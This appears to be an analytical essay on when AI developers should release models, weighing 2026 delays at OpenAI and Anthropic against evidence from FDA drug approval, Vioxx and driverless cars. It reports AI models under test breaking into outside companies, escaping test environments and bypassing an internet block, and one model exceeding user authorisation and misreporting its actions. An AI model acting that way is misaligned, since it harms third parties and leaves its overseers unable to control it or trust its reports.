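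This report is rare in offering evidence about information, knowledge and motive together. But its witnesses were anonymous, and people who run tests don't necessarily know why managers chose a release date. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing faster and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The reply could be partly true. In the earlier example, where each month of testing finds a fifth of the remaining unsafe cases, six months of testing finds 74% of all the unsafe cases and one week finds about 5%. Automation would have to make testing about 26 times as fast for one week to find as many as six months. That speedup is conceivable for tests that put thousands of prepared questions to a model, but less so for testing in which people try to discover what a new model can do.

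A few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models. One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

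The clause could discourage racing, even though it appears to permit it, if OpenAI could respond quickly to a rival's release. In the race example from the two-firm model, each firm earned 0.35 if both waited, 0.43 if it released alone and 0.25 if both released. If a firm could match an early release immediately, its rival would be choosing between 0.35 and 0.25, so the threat to match would deter it from racing. If matching took months, the rival would keep most of its head start and the threat would deter very little.

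Once a rival has released its product, a firm that waits may also protect nobody. In that example, with C = 1 and D = 6, society gets 1.0 whether one firm releases early or both do, because the same customers face the same faults. In practice, a second dangerous product could add to the harm if it had abilities or users the first lacked.

Later the same month, OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, three days after it had finished releasing it. In its account of the mistake, OpenAI wrote that none of the tests it used to approve a release had measured flattery, and that it had released the update despite some expert testers' misgivings.

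OpenAI could therefore have obtained more safety information, and it had a hint that something was wrong. Its account does not suggest that a competitor's plans or a fear of lost sales set the release date. The episode looks more like a result of weak testing than of a race with competitors, although a company under less pressure might have spent another week on the testers' doubts.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and holds back a model

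Anthropic, the maker of Claude, once promised to stop developing a model if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

A developer loses least by pausing when its rivals are far behind, so the new condition makes commercial sense. But the commitment lapses when developers are close together, which is when the two-firm model suggests they are most tempted to race. A commitment that depends on a significant lead may seldom apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

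Anthropic then acted more cautiously than its revised rule required. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement that the company had its first Mythos-class models that same February but did not release them generally until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, while Anthropic strengthened safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amodei estimated that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

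The firm in Choi and colleagues' model waits only to find out whether its product is safe. Anthropic already believed that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous in the wrong hands. It used the four months to build safeguards and give defenders a head start, so the delay could reduce the harm even if the company learned nothing new about Mythos Preview.

The value of the head start depends on how soon attackers could get something similar. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at finding and exploiting software flaws. A near-substitute therefore appeared within about eight months, and the restriction covered the first half of that time. In Commey's model, such a period is valuable because defenders who have the tool first can repair their systems before casual attackers have an equivalent.

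The cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei gave his estimate in a reply to Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's conduct. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, so he had a reason to describe the cost as large. Anthropic also kept selling its other models during the four months. If it lacked the computing capacity to offer Mythos to everybody, it gave up less revenue than the length of the delay suggests.

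### Why did OpenAI release one Astra model and shelve the next?

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It halted internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

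By then OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the critical level. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, this meant that the model, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI thus released a model it had placed in its most dangerous category, less than four weeks after saying publicly that the model might belong there.

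Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute had also found problems when it tested Astra in simulations before its public release. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, on which the institute ran a smaller set of tests. In some runs, Astra continued even after being explicitly told that the target was off limits.

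These figures do not show how often the released product would do the same. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Whether the release was premature depends on whether the safeguards worked well enough, which outsiders can't easily check. There is also no public record of the release date OpenAI had in mind before August, so the halt could have delayed the release by anything from a few days to several weeks.

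At the end of September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also said that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk that it would carry on without permission.

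Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI much less than shelving its first Astra model would have. OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It gave up only the extra profit from an improved version. In terms of the basic model, the first-period profit falls from 1 to a fraction when the firm already sells a similar product, so even a firm with skewed incentives will wait.

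OpenAI still lost some sales, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. About a month later, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that he thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and expected it to remain so at least until OpenAI's next versions arrived. This was his opinion rather than a measurement, and nobody has published an estimate of those lost sales.

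OpenAI may have treated the models differently because their faults would have harmed different people. Customers do not want to pay for an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then conceals it. OpenAI would have borne much of that harm through lost trust, so its interest was close to society's. If somebody uses Astra to help attack a stranger's systems, the harm falls mostly outside the firm because the victim is not a customer.

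Another, less troubling explanation for the difference is that both decisions depended on what OpenAI could fix before release. A developer can block requests for help with cyberattacks, but it has no comparable filter for a model that misbehaves during ordinary work.

In mid-September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that his company had also held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and used this to suggest that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Meta had reason for concern, since a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during a test that summer. But a firm that wants to be left to its own judgement also benefits from being able to cite its own restraint.

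### Six weeks at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next major model. It announced the decision on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the pause would last at least six weeks and could be extended if the company was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

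Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, though some headlines described this as a delayed release. Smaller internal research projects continued. Separately, Anthropic held back the general release of some existing frontier models until it had better systems for detecting misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

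One danger of holding back a finished model is that the company can use it to develop a more capable successor. Postponing training avoids this. Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances its abilities before using that model for research into making later models more capable. The rule exempts security and safety work, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

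Anthropic used the time to tighten the security around its models' weights and to work on the models' behaviour. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its workforce of roughly 5,300, though many came from the teams that build the models. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. However serious each problem was, finding so many is good evidence that there was something to gain from a few more weeks of checking.

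Better security protects the public from criminals with a stolen model, but it also benefits the model's owner, so even a company that cared only about profit would want to do some of this work. Anyone who stole the weights could run a model that Anthropic had spent a fortune to build. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the reason for the delay was to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft.

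Six weeks is a substantial delay for an industry moving this fast, and about half of a three-month lead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would mean that six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve did then.

The financial stakes are large as well. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by about four months, so a company that stops improving its models soon has to compete with products that cost much less. Anthropic has also committed to spending at least $417 billion on renting chips and servers, which it must pay whether or not it has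 a new model to sell.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. A rough upper limit on the cost of the delay comes from assuming that new models caused all of that growth and that the delay pushed every later model back by six weeks. Revenue would then run about 16% below where it would otherwise have been. At the third quarter's level, the loss would be about $2.6 billion a quarter, more than the company's adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion.

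The true cost is probably well below this. Some of the growth came from new customers for existing models, and chips that are not training a new model can serve paying users. Anthropic also kept releasing current-generation models while it held back the next generation. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

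Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%. The rise does not show that the market rewards delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which obliged some funds to buy them. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had also circulated over the weekend, though the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated.

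The benefit to the public is equally uncertain. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that his group's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous abilities at a median of only two or three days. Research continues during the six weeks, so a later training run can start from better methods and make up most of the lost time. The group expects the 14-day rule to do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic follows it throughout a period of rapid progress.

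Lifland's figures measure how much later dangerous models would arrive, without counting what Anthropic does during the pause. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrived only three days late. But by these figures, society would gain less than a tenth of the pause's length in extra time before dangerous models arrived.

### Why do these delays not settle the question?

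Firms in the earlier models also wait before release, so a delay does not prove that a firm's incentives are sound. In the monthly example, a firm liable for a tenth of the harm tested its product for one month, although nine months would have been best for society. To judge whether one month was enough, an outsider would need to know how much harm the next eight months of testing could have prevented.

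Much the same is true when a firm refuses to release a product. In the basic example, the firm with L = 1 abandoned a product only if its chance of being unsafe exceeded 83%, while society would have abandoned it above 50%. A cancellation by such a firm shows that the product looked very likely to be unsafe, but it is no reassurance about the products the firm released with a chance between 50% and 83%.

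Outsiders usually cannot check the original date either. *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay, because only the company knows when training would have begun and only the company will decide when its safety work is good enough. The post still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than an essay or a social media post.

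Anthropic's IPO filing supports the idea that caution is costly. The company warned investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also acknowledged that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that some abilities may be discovered only after release, which could force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

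The warnings show that Anthropic knows what waiting could cost. They are not evidence that it has ever released a model early to protect its revenue, because companies list every risk they can think of in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz also read the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators. The company's 14-day rule and its public commitment to the six-week delay a month later went somewhat further.

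Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and make AI's risks more acute, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called this competition "very real". But he argues that firms also compete to appear responsible. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

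If he is right, caution brings a private reward that the models of Choi and colleagues leave out, and a firm would wait somewhat longer than it would if liability were its only reason to wait. However, his evidence is his own experience of recruitment, and good staff also help a company build more powerful AI models sooner. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes gives something up in the near term for safety and sometimes doesn't, and that outside circumstances sometimes leave it no choice.

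An early release is as hard to interpret as a delay. OpenAI's faster tests might have found nearly as much as the slower ones. Releasing early can also be right for society when harm appears only once people use the product, or when users would lose too much by waiting.

A rival's release can reduce what society gains from a firm's own restraint, so a planner who cared about everybody might also bring the firm's release date forward. Evidence that a firm released a model earlier because of a rival is therefore not enough to show that it released too early. That would require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which we can't observe because each model is released only once.

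The public evidence is also a biased sample, because companies can take credit for delaying a model for safety but have good reason to keep quiet about skipping a month of testing. Developers themselves disclosed most of the delays, whereas OpenAI's shortened tests became public through people who spoke to a newspaper. Counting announcements would therefore overstate how willing developers are to wait.

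A record from before each release would help more than another explanation afterwards. If a developer wrote down its planned release date, which tests were unfinished and what it expected to learn from them, an outside evaluator could later see whether the date had moved and why.

### Harm that happens before release

Many of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while models were being tested or trained. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several of the incidents in the table, and Mint and NDTV are the sources for the last two.

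| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models under test broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models under test broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta | A model under test broke into another company |
| 18 September | Google | A model under test had broken into three companies in May |
| 25 September | OpenAI | A model in training got round a block on internet access |
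| 26 October | Anthropic | Four models left their test environments and entered outside systems |

Postponing public release would not have prevented any of these incidents, because the harm came from the developers' failure to contain their own experiments. In several cases, a mistake had left a test connected to the internet when everyone believed it was sealed off. Longer testing would have given the developers more opportunities to make the same mistake.

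The stopping rule described earlier can include this danger. In the monthly example, society lost 0.1 for each month of delay and should have tested for nine months. If each month of testing also did 0.1 of harm to outsiders on average, the monthly loss would double and society should stop after five months. If the developer contained its tests properly, the longer wait could be worthwhile again.

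Developers were not always the first to notice these incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. Anthropic discovered its three cases only after reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google disclosed its own case four months after it happened, following questions from the Wall Street Journal. Internal testing is supposed to provide safety information before the public is exposed, but in these cases some of the public was exposed before the information came.

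OpenAI detected the September training incident much faster. Its monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training, evaluation and the use of tools by its most capable models until it had better precautions. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving that release would not have affected the incident.

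In response to its own incidents, Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused the riskier kinds of training. This reduces the chance of another break-in, but while the evaluations are suspended, the company learns less before release about what its next model can do.

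## What do medicines and driverless cars show about early release?

Hundreds of drugs have reached the market under different rules, so researchers can make comparisons that single AI releases do not allow. They can also compare the crashes per mile of driverless cars with those of human drivers. Researchers in both fields have therefore been able to estimate the losses, in lives or dollars, from releasing a product too early or too late.

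Most of the medical estimates are about how long the regulator takes to decide. An American company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, and the FDA earns no profit from the sale. Studies of how fast the FDA decides can show what society gains or loses from a delay, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would release drugs too soon if they didn't need approval.

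### What stricter approval cost after 1962

Until 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the maker had not shown it was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works, as well as being safe. It also removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether these changes left patients better off.

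The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To find out whether the 1962 law was responsible, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from the 15 years up to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. The ratio of new drugs in America to new drugs in Britain also fell, from 1.13 to 0.52.

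Peltzman then used prices and sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth. If the old system had let in many useless drugs, their sales should have dropped as doctors and patients found out. Sales hardly changed over four years, so he estimated that a year's new drugs produced $0.4 million of waste in their first year, compared with about $43 million of benefits. Over the life of each year's drugs, he estimated that the law cost consumers between $330 million and $400 million, equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. He warned readers to treat these figures as orders of magnitude.

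Fifteen observations are weak evidence that one law caused the whole fall. Steady sales are also weak evidence that a drug works, since many illnesses improve without treatment and a patient can credit a useless pill for years. Peltzman tried to address the second problem by checking how hospitals and expert panels judged the drugs, and reached the same conclusion.

The paper's bigger limitation on the question of release timing is that it leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. His estimate of $330–400 million counts the cost of delay but doesn't subtract the value of any injuries the delay prevented. Preventing thalidomide injuries can't be counted as a benefit of the new law, because the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old one. The figure also combines delay from the extra testing required of companies with delay from the longer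 reviews the FDA could conduct.

Sales figures can also understate the losses from delay. Mulligan (2022) revisits Peltzman's method and points out that people waiting for a treatment may turn to harmful remedies that the FDA does not regulate. He applies the method to Covid-19 vaccines, where C was very large because faster approval helped the wider economy as well as the people vaccinated.

### Do faster reviews let dangerous drugs through?

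In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. It now aims to decide within six months on the most urgent drugs and within ten on most others. This law changed the speed of review but not the standard of proof, so it is a better test of the regulator's timing than the 1962 law.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, combined data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals. They estimated that faster review gained companies $7–11 billion and consumers $7–20 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 life-years. They meant this as an extreme upper limit, because they attributed every withdrawal to faster review and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped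 nobody.

The life-year loss is an estimate of years that patients actually lost, whereas the gain is a sum of money, including the companies' profits, converted at $100,000 per life-year. Consumers' gains alone would convert to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years, and the low end of that range is not far above the loss.

A more serious problem is that Philipson and colleagues counted harm from reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, and most harmful reactions are never reported. They counted 1,349 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx this way. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues instead compared patients insured by Kaiser Permanente who took Vioxx with others who took similar painkillers. In 2005 they estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these cases were fatal, as Graham's group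 assumed, about 39,000 to 62,000 people died.

The table applies Philipson and colleagues' own figure of 16.2 years lost per death to Graham's estimate.

| | Life-years |
|---|---|
| Gain from faster review | 140,000 to 310,000 |
| Loss from all withdrawn drugs, from reports to the FDA | At most 56,000 |
| Loss from Vioxx alone, from Graham's estimate | 627,000 to 998,000 |
| Part of that loss if faster review brought Vioxx forward by a year | 118,000 to 187,000 |

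By Graham's estimate, the harm from a single drug exceeded the benefit of faster review. The deaths cost between $32 billion and $232 billion, depending on how one values and discounts a year of life, while the benefit of faster review was at most $31 billion.

Faster review doesn't deserve all the blame for this, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. The last row is based on the assumption that approval would have come a year later, and that Vioxx would have left the market on the same date with steady sales until then. The loss is then about the same size as the low estimate of the gain. Sandra Kweder, another FDA official, also dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the output of a mathematical model. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether faster review was worthwhile, and the answer depends mostly on how one counts the harm from one widely used drug.

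Deadlines might also do harm by making reviewers hurry at the end. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They first reported that 14% of the pre-deadline drugs and 3% of the others were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The FDA pointed out mistakes, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

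Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change the ratio substantially. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, later found the same pattern over a longer period. Approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more withdrawals and safety warnings. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that reviewers were cutting short the final discussions, in which they settle warning labels and risk-management plans.

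Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they are more likely both to reach the deadline and to cause problems later. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching similar drugs, but matching can't remove differences that only the reviewers could see. They also accept that deadlines could do more good than harm.

### How often do safety problems appear after approval?

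Some safety information arrives only after a drug is on sale, however long the FDA spends reviewing it. In a 2017 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 new medicines that the FDA had approved between 2001 and 2010. They found at least one withdrawal, new black box warning or official safety announcement for 71 of the medicines, or 32%. Half of these actions came more than about four years after approval.

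Downing and colleagues also found more problems among drugs that the FDA had approved close to a deadline, but fewer among those it had reviewed in under 200 days. A quick review may therefore mean that the evidence was clear, and is not a sign of carelessness.

A later warning doesn't prove that the FDA approved a drug too soon, and Downing's count doesn't measure how many patients were harmed. Companies had withdrawn only three of the 222 medicines for safety reasons. The rest of the 71 stayed on sale with better instructions. Few cancer drugs that the FDA approves on early evidence are withdrawn for safety reasons either. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 had some later safety action but only two left the market for safety reasons. The share with a later action is higher than Downing's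 mainly because it includes ordinary warnings. Only six of the 52 drugs got a new black box warning.

Choi and colleagues' model allows only two kinds of product, safe and unsafe. Dangers discovered after a medicine's release usually apply only to some patients or some doses, so doctors can avoid those uses and keep prescribing the drug for others. Early release is more valuable when society can respond this way, because a bad result doesn't mean giving up the whole product.

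### What did Merck do when it saw the risk?

Vioxx shows how one company behaved when evidence of harm emerged after it released a product. Merck began selling Vioxx in May 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach. In March 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older drug.

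Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was right or whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. Merck went on selling Vioxx to millions of people while the question was open. The label carried a warning from April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking Vioxx as among those taking a placebo.

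The firm in Choi and colleagues' model acts on bad news at once, but Merck sold Vioxx for 64 months, 54 of them after the first trial. Merck had little reason to find out quickly whether the drug was safe, because a good result would have added something to sales of about $2.5 billion a year, while a bad one would have ended them.

*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* reports that three manufacturers, including Merck, paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, one of which was Vioxx, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. The researchers chose their cases because the reactions were severe, so the study can't show how common such failures are.

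In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits over Vioxx. That is about 15% of the lowest estimate of what the deaths cost. Under the agreement condition, L = D/(1 + C), a firm that pays such a small share has the right incentive only if users gain between five and six times as much as the firm earns. That seems unlikely for a painkiller with many substitutes, although the comparison is only as reliable as Graham's estimate.

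### Should driverless cars wait until they are nearly perfect?

The argument for releasing driverless cars early is that people are already dying in crashes with human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the American road safety agency, as saying in 2016 that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. Every year spent perfecting a car that is already safer than a human driver therefore allows deaths that releasing it would have prevented.

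In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, published *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. The report compares three policies, which would allow driverless cars onto the market when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. It describes 500 scenarios, which differ in how the cars are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

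According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all the scenarios over 15 years. Over 30 years, waiting saved about as many lives at best, and more than half a million fewer at worst.

These results come from a model and depend heavily on the assumption that cars on the road improve faster than cars in development. A rough calculation with invented adoption figures shows why. If cars 10% safer than human drivers covered a tenth of all miles for five years, they would save about 1,800 lives, assuming 35,200 deaths a year without them. If experience from those miles also brought forward, by five years, the day when cars 75% safer than human drivers cover half of all miles, that would save another 66,000 lives.

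Almost all of the benefit comes from what developers learn when the cars are in use. If they could learn as much from simulations and a small supervised fleet, most of the 66,000 would disappear. The case for early release would then rest on the 1,800, which a single serious fault shared by every car could outweigh. Early accidents could also turn the public against the cars and delay the safer ones.

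### What happened to Cruise and Waymo?

Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had one such accident. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The fault in Cruise's software appeared only in a very unusual situation, so it is a good example of what testing before release can miss. Once it appeared, the release was easy to reverse. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later the company took all its driverless cars off the road. It then recalled 950 cars to correct their software.

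One accident can't show whether Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Much of the damage to the company came from how it handled the evidence. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first report to federal regulators and later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Like Merck, Cruise knew about the harm before the authorities did. But because there was a video and the state could suspend Cruise's permits at once, the delay lasted weeks instead of years.

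The public did not turn against driverless cars in general. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, continued to expand. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences as numbers of crashes, which readers can use to estimate the totals.

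| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% |

The first row rests on only about three Waymo crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 82% and 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement. Waymo produces these figures itself, but a peer-reviewed journal accepted its earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record is weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

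At this level of safety, delay leads to more injuries. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If human drivers covered those miles instead, there would be about 56 more injury crashes a month. Applying the stopping rule requires this kind of estimate of the harm from waiting.

Waymo's cars are already more than 75% safer than human drivers, and probably close to 90% safer for serious crashes, so their success is not evidence for releasing cars that are only 10% safer. Waymo's record supports a slow, staged release at least as well as an early one, because the company tested for years with people at the wheel and opened one city at a time.

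It would also be very hard to tell that a car was 10% safer. If human drivers cause 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 22 billion miles for an even chance of showing 10% fewer deaths with 95% confidence. At Waymo's present pace, that would take about a century. Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers could detect a difference in them sooner, but they don't always predict deaths.

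### How much of this applies to general-purpose AI?

The clearest lesson for AI developers is that average results can hide the most important harm. Philipson and colleagues' estimate looked favourable until someone counted the deaths from one drug differently. Many harmless AI releases would likewise be weak evidence of safety if one bad release could outweigh them all.

Merck and Cruise also give reason to doubt that a firm will act on bad news as promptly as Gans's planner does. Outsiders could eventually check Merck's account against trials and Cruise's against a video. With an AI model, they may have nothing to check the developer's records against.

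Other parts of the evidence are harder to apply to general-purpose AI models. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, and Waymo's cars only have to drive. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and help a criminal. The chance of harm differs in each use, so no single p describes the model, and a developer that has shown one use to be safe has learned little about the others.

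Deaths and crashes are also easy to count, and they can be compared with the rate for human drivers. Fraud victims may never learn that an AI model helped write the messages that deceived them. Even with a complete count of these frauds, researchers would have to estimate how many would have happened anyway. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether having the model is 10% better or worse than not having it.

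Medical researchers get such estimates from control groups. A developer could do the same for some uses, for example by giving a model to half of a group of doctors and comparing their diagnoses with those of the other half. But nobody can run a trial to measure a model's effect on elections or internet security, because the effects would also reach people without access to the model.

Finally, Vioxx did its harm one patient at a time, and car crashes mostly do theirs one crash at a time. Withdrawing Vioxx a year earlier, after four years of mistakes, would still have prevented roughly a fifth of the harm. Some harm from AI models, such as harm from bad medical advice, would build up in the same way. But if someone used a model to shut down a power grid, withdrawing the model the next day would undo none of the damage.

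## Can liability or taxes make a firm wait as long as society would want?

Liability alone can, in principle, make a single firm wait as long as society would want. The firm must be liable for D/(1 + C), which is 5 in the worked example, where the harm is 10 and the firm collects half the benefit. But the firm may not have that much money, victims may be unable to prove who harmed them, and the firm may believe its product is safer than everyone else thinks. A tax paid before any harm occurs can help with the first two problems, but it doesn't fully resolve the disagreement about risk.

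### What if the firm can't afford the damages?

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 as if it cost $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. They therefore take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions.

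The same thing happens to release dates. Suppose a court would make the firm pay 5 if the product with p = 0.3 and q = 0.8 proved unsafe.

| Most the firm can pay | Release now | Test first | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.40 | Tests |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | Tests |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | Releases |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.64 | Releases |

The firm stops testing if it can pay less than about 2.9 in damages. Raising the court's award from 5 to 50 would make no difference to a firm with only 2.

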